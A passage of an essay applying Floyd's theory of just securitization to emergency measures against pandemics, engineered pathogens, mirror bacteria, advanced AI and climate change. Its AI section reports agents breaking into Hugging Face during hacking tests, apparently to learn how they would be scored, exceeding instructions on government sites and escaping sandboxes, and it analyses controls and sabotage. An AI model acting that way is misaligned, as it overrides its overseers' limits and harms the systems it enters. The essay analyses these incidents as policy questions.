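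In April 2020 Nigeria's human rights commission reported that security forces enforcing the lockdown had killed 18 people, at a time when the country had recorded 12 deaths from Covid-19. Okoli and Ngwu, in *Of Gainers, Losers, and Victims*, call the lockdown "over-securitized" and recommend one that relies on incentives and moral persuasion. Their criticism is compatible with Floyd's theory, which could permit a lockdown and still condemn the way security forces enforced it.

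Other critics object to treating the pandemic as a security matter. *The threat of thinking in threats* criticizes the language of war and invisible enemies, and contrasts President Trump, who spoke of a "Chinese virus", with international officials who called for cooperation. Joppke (2026), in *Neoliberalism and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, sees authoritarianism and technocracy in the lockdowns themselves. Floyd's conditions leave out part of Joppke's complaint, because they don't cover who took the decision or whether a parliament could have taken it. The case for blaming war talk is weaker, because New Zealand's border closure would have harmed stranded citizens just as much under a more warlike slogan.

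Some governments did too little. In a 2021 talk, Floyd cited Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, as an example of a leader who failed to securitize. She noted that Brazilians were protesting for emergency measures and vaccines while people elsewhere protested against them. By then Brazil had recorded more than 600,000 deaths.

### If the next virus is far deadlier

Suppose a virus infects 60 per cent of a country's 67 million people. If it kills 1 per cent of those infected, roughly as Covid-19 did in rich countries before vaccines, about 400,000 people die. An engineered virus that spread as easily but killed 20 per cent of those infected would kill about 8 million. Almost any measure likely to stop the second virus would be proportionate, so whether a measure was justified would depend mostly on its chance of success and the rules of conduct.

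A deadlier virus might make stay-at-home orders less useful, because frightened people would stay at home anyway. But staff might also stop coming to power stations, water works and food warehouses. Governments might then want powers that few used in 2020, such as seizing protective equipment or ordering essential staff to work. Forcing someone to accept a 20 per cent chance of death is a very serious harm. A stockpile of good respirators, bought through an ordinary budget, would make such an order much harder to justify.

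Governments can also do much to prevent an engineered outbreak by ordinary means. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA by post, and Canadian researchers used such orders to reconstruct the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, in work published in 2018. A law could require suppliers to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, which would be no more extraordinary than requiring pharmacists to check prescriptions. Licences for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes are equally routine. Pausing public funding is too, as the United States did from 2014 to 2017 for certain experiments that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous.

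The DNA checks are imperfect. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. This is poor evidence that ordinary politics has failed, because the team found the weakness in a harmless test and ordinary cooperation largely fixed it.

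Inspecting another country's laboratories against its will is an extraordinary measure. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Iraq is the main precedent for coercion. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council forced Iraq to accept inspections, backed by sanctions and the threat of force. Iraq admitted to having had an offensive biological weapons programme only in 1995, after inspectors found that it couldn't account for tonnes of imported bacterial growth medium.

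Coercive inspections like these could be justified if there was specific evidence of a weapon and the state had refused a voluntary visit. The sanctions that backed them also count as harm, and in Iraq they contributed to severe hardship among civilians. An armed attack on a laboratory has to meet a further test because the explosion might release the microbe. Even a well-founded fear of a weapon wouldn't justify a raid that was more likely to start an epidemic than to prevent one.

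### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which don't currently exist. The molecules of life can be left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins in every known organism consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants while evading many of their defences. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either.

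The group included researchers who had worked towards making mirror cells. They thought success was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody attempt it or fund an attempt unless strong evidence showed that the cells would be safe. They wanted work on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, to continue.

The scientists' requests fall within ordinary politics. A country could go further and make it a crime to build a mirror bacterium, much as many countries ban reproductive cloning of humans, and its police could enforce the ban with normal warrants. The ban would do little harm, because nobody yet depends on the organism.

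Enforcing the ban abroad by military force would fail the condition of just reason today. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium, and no laboratory is known to be close. The evidence of harm is also indirect. Researchers can test how immune cells react to mirror proteins, but the decisive experiment would require building the bacterium, which they want to prevent. It is also unclear whether the bacterium would find enough food. Much of what bacteria eat has a handedness too, though some nutrients, such as glycerol, do not.

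The judgement would change if a laboratory were close to completing a viable cell, new experiments supported the warning, and the laboratory's government refused to intervene. There would then be a specific danger and probably a just cause. Inspections or sanctions would still have to be tried before military force if they were as likely to stop the work. Waiting for the first infections would be a mistake, because a bacterium that had spread through soil and wildlife might be impossible to remove.

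### What governments have agreed since Covid-19

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The agreement was still not in force in October 2026. Countries can sign it only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. The annex was originally due to reach the Assembly in May 2026. Under the planned sharing system, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO in an emergency, at least half of that as a donation.

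Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on cross-border outbreaks, took effect for most countries in September 2025. They add a "pandemic emergency", a higher alert level than the one the WHO declared for Covid-19. The United States rejected the amendments, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

Neither text creates emergency powers over governments. The agreement expressly says that the WHO can't order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. Both texts are examples of politicization, and if they work, they should make emergency measures harder to justify. A country that can count on vaccines within months has less reason to keep its schools or borders closed for years.

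The table applies Floyd's conditions to the main measures.

| Measure | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home order for a few weeks against a fast, lethal virus | Could pass | Chance of success, when officials can't wait to see whether advice works |
| School closure for a few weeks while the risk to children is unknown | Could pass | Macro-proportionality |
| School closure for a year or more, for a disease that rarely harms children | Cannot pass | Macro-proportionality |
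| Closed border with compulsory quarantine | Depends on a fact | Whether the disease is already spreading inside the country |
| Vaccine mandate for all adults | Depends on a fact | How well the vaccine prevents transmission, or whether hospitals would otherwise overflow |
| Compulsory use of an under-tested vaccine | Cannot pass | Least harmful option, since volunteers could take it |
| Secret tracking of phone locations | Depends on a fact | Whether investigators and voluntary apps can keep up |
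| Detention of dengue patients | Cannot pass | Effectiveness, since most carriers have no symptoms |
| Shooting people who break a curfew | Cannot pass | Right to life |
| Coercive inspection of a foreign laboratory | Depends on a fact | Whether there is specific evidence of a weapon |
| Armed attack on a foreign laboratory | Depends on a fact | Whether it would destroy the microbe without releasing it, after inspection has failed |
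| Military enforcement of a ban on mirror bacteria today | Cannot pass | Just reason |
| DNA screening, laboratory licences, a national law against mirror bacteria | No need to pass | These are ordinary politics |

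## Which measures against advanced AI could be justified?

Advanced AI has no record comparable to the infections, deaths and earlier outbreaks that people can use to judge a lockdown. Some researchers expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, and fear that nobody would be able to control it. Others think this danger is mostly speculation. Proposed measures range from outside audits to air strikes on data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI systems.

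No published work appears to apply Floyd's theory to these proposals, so the verdicts here are independent applications of her conditions.

### Has anyone securitized AI?

Much American talk about AI already resembles security talk. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analyzed 25 "speech acts": documents, statements and articles from US government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages with 30 themes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared. They found two ways of presenting AI as a security matter. Threat-based texts name an opponent, often China, and call for urgent action. Risk-based texts describe harms that could come from many sources and recommend rules and monitoring, which resembles what Corry calls riskification.

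The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its 2019 report. Military themes made up 10.7 per cent of the report's labels and regulation 3.3 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, military themes made up 1.6 per cent and regulation 20.3 per cent.

Scientists and technical groups mostly named humanity as the referent object. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety did so in a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this statement as threat-based. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, also warned of existential risks but asked for research and international governance, not emergency powers.

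A sample of 25 texts is small, and counting themes can't show whether an audience accepted the claims. Jakaria's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation* studied 44 documents and also found a debate polarized between optimism and concern. But both studies are about language, and Floyd's moral theory applies only once someone takes extraordinary measures.

By late October 2026, neither the United States nor China seems to have taken any emergency measures against AI itself. On 4 October President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). His administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI of every kind. Clayton's duties include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", which Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption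 doesn’t leave workers behind* calls a fine starting place. So far his task is to coordinate government agencies and write a report within 120 days, although putting an intelligence chief in charge of "threats" does look like securitization.

China's planning has gone a little further. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But planning for an emergency is still ordinary politics, as when a city plans for floods. In Floyd's terms, AI has undergone at most a rhetorical securitization in both countries.

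### Is there a just cause?

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is the closest thing to an official summary of the evidence. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, broadly agreed that existing systems lacked the ability to escape human control permanently but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without supervision. They disagreed about how likely a future loss of control was.

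A few months later, AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, entered real systems without authorization. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would be scored. Other agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. According to a Norwegian report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, they found digital keys to Department of Education data but collected only public information. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized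 activity linked to its agents.

An AI system would be an objective existential threat if it *could* do enormous harm and probably *would*. These incidents are evidence mainly about whether it would. AI systems have now misbehaved outside the artificial tests that researchers designed to provoke them, which a sceptic could still deny before 2026. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI system could do enormous harm. None is known to have killed anyone, and breaking into a company's computers is little evidence that a system could disable a country's food supply.

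Sceptics also give reasons why such incidents need not lead to catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can control it with familiar methods, such as limiting what each system can access. They oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence, partly because concentrating control over AI in a few hands creates dangers of its own. A sceptic could point out that the breakout before OpenAI's September pause began with a misconfigured system, which engineers know how to fix.

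The sceptics seem right that nobody has shown AI in general to be an objective existential threat to humanity. Their disagreement with the worried experts, like the widely varying estimates of extinction risk, is about systems that don't exist yet. However, the incidents should worry the sceptics more than *AI as Normal Technology* suggests, because limiting access is the safeguard that failed.

Threats much smaller than extinction could also provide a just cause, since Floyd's theory covers threats to individual people. If investigators found that a particular group of AI agents had gained access to the controls of a city's water supply and was likely to shut it down, the government would have a just cause to act against those agents. It could cut off a data centre without needing a theory of superintelligence first.

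### Pauses, audits and licences

A company that stops its own training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, needs no more justification than a carmaker that stops a production line. Outside audits and licences are equally ordinary. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares AI licensing with existing American systems. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration controls whether a new drug moves from one stage of development to the next. Under a similar scheme, an AI developer would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that its model will be safe, before starting to develop it.

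Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells agree that governments can require developers to report on their training and testing without securitizing AI, since aviation and drug companies face similar duties. But they think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. That may be true as a prediction about politics, but it doesn't follow from Floyd's definition of securitization, which depends on harm. The United States, for example, requires a federal licence for every nuclear power station without declaring an emergency.

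Secrecy about research could more easily become an emergency measure. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* warns that the danger comes from research as well as development, which may tempt governments to classify findings. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. Prosecuting scientists for publishing ideas about AI would be a much more serious restriction than requiring a licence, and it would have to meet Floyd's conditions.

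### Are the milder measures working?

OpenAI has paused work on its most advanced models twice. In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped some training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September, but accounts of the cause differ. Teknisk Ukeblad links the pause to the agents on government websites, while UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* links it to a research model that exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after cutting off internet access during the training of its most advanced models. It expects to need more pauses.

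In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match it.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promise to monitor models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they also accept outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

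These measures have done some good. Pauses cost OpenAI money and delayed its work, which is one sign of sincerity. OpenAI also let outsiders look for weaknesses, which is far better than discovering them through another attack. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, announced on 23 October that they had found several new weaknesses. According to 24.kg's Russian-language report *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей*, OpenAI says it has repaired those in its active defences, but the researchers had not yet confirmed all the repairs.

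Ordinary politics has arguably failed when a measure is fixed and then fails again. OpenAI strengthened its controls after the summer, and in September a model got past them, so one company's voluntary controls have come close to meeting that test for failure.

Voluntary controls, however, are only the weakest form of ordinary politics. Druzin and colleagues recount that in March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause, and no pause followed. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, then signed a narrower law in 2025 that requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. The federal government is still considering a reporting duty. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have to notify the government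 of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by legislation.

A government that has not yet tried licences, binding inspections or penalties can't claim that ordinary politics has failed. So under Floyd's theory, nobody currently has a duty to take emergency measures against AI. Whether anyone is permitted to take them is a separate question.

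### A halt ordered by one government

A government could make a company's pause mandatory. In 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. This was ordinary politics because existing law let them ground unsafe aircraft. A licensing law could give a regulator the same power over an AI model that had escaped its controls, and no emergency would be needed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests that without such a law, American emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI, but only in a true emergency.

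Stopping all large training runs is a much bigger step. The 2023 open letter called for a government moratorium if companies wouldn't pause voluntarily. In October 2025, a public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Such a ban might not count as securitization if it were passed into law after normal debate, but it would if a president imposed it overnight by decree, closing laboratories and putting thousands of people out of work.

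Macro-proportionality would rarely rule out a halt. The benefits that AI would have brought during the halt count as harm, because people lose them. If a two-year halt delayed medical advances that would have saved 200,000 people a year, 400,000 people would die as a result. But in a population of 8 billion, the halt would still do more good than harm if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 20,000. Anyone who sincerely believes in the danger will therefore find the halt proportionate.

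The requirement of just reason matters more. Supporters of a halt would argue that AI improves within months, so a government that waits for proof of a threat will act too late. This is a good argument for a short halt after a specific failure, because the harm is small and investigators can use the time to find out what went wrong. It is a weaker argument for an indefinite halt to every large training run, including those of companies whose systems have done nothing alarming.

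The halt's chance of success is also uncertain, because training could continue abroad. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of building a catastrophic system during the period of the halt. The chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent. If three of the companies are in the country that halts, the chance falls to 19 per cent. But if their engineers and investors move to the other two and double the risk at each, it is 36 per cent. The halt would still lower the risk, but mandatory safety standards that kept the work in the country might lower it as much with far less disruption.

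An emergency halt to all large training runs would therefore fail the condition of just reason today. It could pass if tests showed that the next generation of systems was likely to be uncontrollable and the halt would not simply move the work elsewhere.

### A halt enforced across borders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants to solve the problem of training abroad by stopping it everywhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out the institute's favoured plan. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They could later use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might last for decades, until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with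 three other possible futures:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgment of two people who believe that losing control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. A reader who doubts this would rate several rows differently. In rating the risk of war under a Halt as "low", the two also seem to assume that the great powers have agreed to it.

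In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Any group of advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The threshold is this low because 16 H100s, each doing roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, could reach the training limit in about two years of continuous use. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want states to be willing to bomb a data centre that defies the ban.

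The parts of this plan differ greatly in severity. Chip registers and inspections that states accept by treaty are ordinary politics, like arms control. Building the Off Switch without using it would mostly consist of such measures and would give governments an alternative to using force later. But inspectors would have to visit universities and small firms that use 20 chips for weather forecasts or drug research, and Floyd's rule that measures must aim only at the threat would limit what they could examine there.

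Sanctions against a state that refuses to join an AI agreement would be extraordinary measures if they caused serious hardship, as those against Iraq did. Justifying them would require evidence that the state was training dangerous systems, not just that it had refused to sign.

Bombing a data centre in a country that never agreed to the ban fails the condition of just reason today. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the evidence is already sufficient. In their view, developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand the result, so a superintelligent system would almost certainly pursue goals nobody intended, and it could defeat any attempt to stop it. They would add that this failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

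The reply has some force, because Floyd's standard doesn't require a disaster to happen first. Astronomers also predict impacts from theory, but they have checked that theory against thousands of observed orbits, while nobody has been able to test a theory about how superintelligent systems behave. Many experts who know the argument reject it or give it a low probability. Such an argument can justify a great deal of research and regulation, but it doesn't seem strong enough to justify killing the night-shift workers at a data centre.

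This verdict could change quickly. There would be a just reason to use force if evidence showed that a particular facility was about to produce a system that had defeated every control in testing, and the government refused inspection. Force would still have to meet the macro-proportionality requirement, and the risk of war with a nuclear-armed state would count heavily against it.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

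*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes rivalry between states rather than agreement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state seeking sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

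The paper warns that a rival's superintelligence might escape control or give the rival the power to dominate everyone else. The second danger is a just cause only if the rival is likely to use that power to destroy or subjugate others. Under Floyd's theory, a democracy facing annexation has a just cause, but one that is only losing its lead in technology does not, because that loss doesn't threaten anyone's survival. An autocracy could appeal to the survival of its people, but not to that of its regime.

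Even with a just cause, sabotage must reduce the danger to be justified. Spoiling a training run might delay a rival by six months, but if neither side uses that time to make AI safer or to negotiate, the danger returns unchanged. The risk of war, however, is immediate. If an attack had a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 500 million people, its expected toll would be 5 million. To be proportionate, it would have to cut the risk of human extinction by at least 1 in 1,600, and a six-month delay alone may not reduce that risk at all.

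Civilians would also be in danger, because data centres are often near homes and support hospitals, schools and banks (The Diplomatic Insight, *AI Militarization, Data Centers, and the New Architecture of Risk*). Data centres have already become targets, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 (Dawn, *From battlefields to data centres*, 2026). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building AI data centres away from cities, which would reduce the danger. An attacker would still have to choose the least harmful effective method, so it could not bomb a building if corrupting the software inside would work.

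The three authors would probably object that they are describing an existing situation, in which no state would let a rival gain total dominance unopposed, and that a clear threat of sabotage makes actual sabotage unnecessary. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, questions the assumption behind this, arguing that the strategy works only if national security agencies take a leading role in AI, and that publishing such doctrines encourages them to do so. Barnett and Scher add that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what was happening and interfere.

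Sabotage to stop a rival from getting ahead therefore can't be justified. Sabotaging a particular system might be justified if there were good evidence that the system was likely to cause a catastrophe, the state building it had refused inspection, and the method was unlikely to kill people or start a war. A cyberattack could meet the last condition far more easily than a missile strike.

### Racing to build it first

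Other writers want their own country to win the AI race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States must lead the free world to superintelligence before China gets there. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, goes further and urges military leaders to treat the competition as an existential contest for human civilization.

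Floyd defines extraordinary measures by the harm they cause or risk, so such a programme could count as one even if Congress funded it through an ordinary budget. If superintelligence might kill everyone, as Aschenbrenner accepts, a state that rushes to build it is imposing an enormous risk on people who never agreed to it. Seizing private laboratories or chips for the project would make it more clearly extraordinary.

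The programme's supporters also have to say what the threat is. If it is superintelligence itself, building it sooner is unlikely to prevent it. If it is domination by China, supporters need evidence that China is close to dominating other countries, and they have to count the added risk of extinction as a harm. They can't cite the risk of extinction to justify the programme and then ignore it when weighing the harms.

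To succeed, the project would also have to meet many challenges. Barnett and Scher list seven, including keeping the lead, keeping the technology from terrorists, avoiding war and preventing those in charge from seizing power. If the project had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all seven would be only about 21 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 48 per cent.

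Aschenbrenner argues that someone will build superintelligence anyway, and that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the critical moment to work on safety, whereas two countries running level can't. This would be persuasive if the race were certain to happen and the country's own programme didn't speed it up. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his story helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The essay relies on Sears's finding that states fail to deal with threats to humanity when they put national security first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention the more specific danger that rivals may bomb a country's data centres because it is close to building superintelligence.

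On present evidence, a crash AI programme fails the deciding condition, which is chance of success. Agreed limits with verification seem at least as likely to protect people and would add much less risk. A state that had offered its rivals a fair halt with inspections and been refused would have a better case, but it would still have to show that racing protected people better than continuing to regulate and negotiate.

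National security policy can sometimes protect other countries too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that requires its companies to guard their models against Chinese theft. The same protection keeps the models from terrorists everywhere. A government can adopt such a rule without declaring an emergency, and the rule provides most of the safety expected from the crash programme without adding to the race.

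### Attacks by private people

In 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against advanced AI development. According to a passage of the article quoted by a reader on Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of AI executives, and he had written online about existential risk. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence.

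Because Floyd drops the requirement of legitimate authority, her theory doesn't rule out emergency action just because private people take it. It rules out violence against people who work on AI for other reasons. Killing an executive would not stop AI development, since the company would appoint another one and its competitors would carry on. It would also discredit people who campaign for regulation, so it would probably do worse than lawful protest. An engineer at an AI company is not about to kill anyone, and attacking her would violate her right to life.

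Even a very high estimate of the danger from AI doesn't justify a private attack that won't reduce it, though someone who expects extinction within a few years might answer that ordinary morality no longer applies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect roughly that outcome if nothing changes, and they still oppose violence by individuals. The two views are consistent, because they think only governments acting together could stop AI everywhere.

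Sabotaging equipment without violence against people is less harmful but has the same problem. Burning down one data centre would leave the others running, and each small group of saboteurs would be relying on its own judgment about a question on which experts disagree. Peacefully blocking an office entrance, a much milder form of civil disobedience, usually harms people too little to count as an extraordinary measure, although the protesters may have to accept a fine.

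| Measure | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses, outside audits, licences, incident reporting | No need to pass | These are ordinary politics |
| Emergency order to stop one system that has broken out of its controls | Could pass | Just reason, if investigators have evidence that the system is likely to endanger lives |
| Emergency halt to all large training runs in one country | Depends on a fact | Whether tests show that the next systems are likely to be uncontrollable, and whether the work would move abroad |
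| International halt with inspections that states accept by treaty | No need to pass | This is ordinary politics |
| Severe sanctions on a state that refuses to join | Depends on a fact | Whether the state is training dangerous systems |
| Force against a data centre in such a state today | Cannot pass | Just reason |
| Covert sabotage of a particular system | Depends on a fact | Whether it is likely to cause a catastrophe, after the state has refused inspection |
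| Sabotage or strikes to stop a rival from getting ahead | Cannot pass | Just reason, since losing a lead doesn't threaten survival |
| Crash programme to build superintelligence first | Cannot pass on present evidence | Chance of success compared with agreed limits |
| Private violence against people who work on AI | Cannot pass | Right to life, and chance of success |
| Private sabotage of data centres | Cannot pass on present evidence | Just reason, and chance of success |

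## Which measures against climate change and nuclear weapons could be justified?

Climate change and nuclear weapons already exist, so deciding whether emergency measures against them are justified takes less guesswork than it does for future AI systems. But both threats raise other difficulties. Climate change builds up over decades, and nearly everyone contributes to it. Nuclear weapons belong to governments whose job is to keep people safe.

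### A climate emergency in 2037

Floyd sets her "Climate disaster" case in January 2037. In the previous year, climate change drove two violent conflicts in Africa and caused at least one epidemic, and 200,000 people died. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* describes an international and a domestic emergency response. A UN regime would oblige every member state to cut emissions until climate change stopped or got no worse. A new body working with the Security Council would enforce it, and states that disobeyed would face heavy sanctions and lose their membership of international institutions. Within its own country, each government would restrict driving and flying, and the police could inspect businesses and monitor people's energy use.

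The ordinary alternative to emergency measures is the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its members promised to keep warming below 2°C, but each sets its own target, and the main penalty for a weak one is embarrassment. Floyd would allow this approach months, perhaps 18 or more, so that a temporary fall in emissions is not mistaken for lasting progress. Fossil-fuel emissions fell by about 5 per cent during the 2020 lockdowns, for example, but had nearly recovered by the end of 2021.

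By 2037, however, the Paris Agreement will be more than 20 years old. Waiting another 18 months would make sense only if governments had just adopted something new.

The deaths in Floyd's case may not lie in the future either. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, put heat-related deaths at about 546,000 a year between 2012 and 2021. Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) attributed 37 per cent of heat deaths in the places they studied to human-caused warming. Multiplying the two figures gives a crude estimate of about 200,000 deaths a year from that warming, so there is arguably a just cause already. But cutting emissions would do almost nothing for people in danger next summer. Heat warnings and cooled buildings would protect them far better.

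### Is ordinary climate politics failing?

The UN Environment Programme compares national policies with the Paris goals every year. Its October 2026 report, summarized in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. To keep the overshoot beyond 1.5°C as small as possible, emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15 per cent.

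In November the annual UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended without an overall agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a proposed pact that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) adds that the draft kept references to carbon capture, which opponents feared would become an excuse to keep producing oil and gas. Countries did adopt many narrower decisions, and about 80 promised to get 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

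According to Floyd, the sign that ordinary politics is failing is that emissions do not fall enough for temperatures to stabilize. By that standard it is failing, although it has achieved something. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, their policies put the world on course for 3 to 3.5°C of warming.

Governments have also barely tried some ordinary options. A small group of countries was able to block any mention of fossil fuels at Antalya because the conference works by consensus, and the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports growing calls to change that rule. The EU began charging for the carbon in some imports only in January 2026. Floyd doesn't require actors to invent new policies before they resort to emergency measures, so on a strict reading the world may already have satisfied last resort. That conclusion seems premature, because majority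 voting and carbon tariffs would harm far fewer people than sanctions and police inspections.

### What "climate emergency" has meant so far

By early 2021 nearly 1,500 governments, most of them local, had declared a climate emergency. In *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations*, Stacey examines declarations in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand and finds that their legal status is somewhere between an emergency measure and political rhetoric. The declaration that the House of Commons passed in May 2019 gave ministers and police no new powers.

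Some places did change their plans. The Climate Mobilization, a campaign group, lists communities that moved their zero-emissions date from 2050 to 2040 or earlier, and others that sought new legal powers. *Beyond the words*, an article on the campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration, reports a 2025 study that found more ambitious planning among councils in the Australian state of Victoria. It leaves open whether emissions fell. Hölscher, Smeds and colleagues (2025) write in *Crisis as catalyst?* that cities are still not taking radical, swift action.

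These climate emergency declarations involve no extraordinary measures, so in Floyd's terms they are rhetorical securitizations. They are also easy to undo. In mid-2025, Durham County Council became the first British council to formally withdraw its declaration, according to Climate Emergency Declaration's *UK*. This did not require giving up any powers, as ending a real state of emergency would have.

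Opponents of climate policy sometimes use the language of survival too. McLaren and Corry (2023) describe arguments that climate policy threatens ways of life that depend on fossil fuels, and that this threat justifies extraordinary measures. Floyd's test of a just referent object requires a social order to respect the basic needs of outsiders. These ways of life would fail it because they contribute to flooding and starvation elsewhere.

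### Could emergency powers cut emissions?

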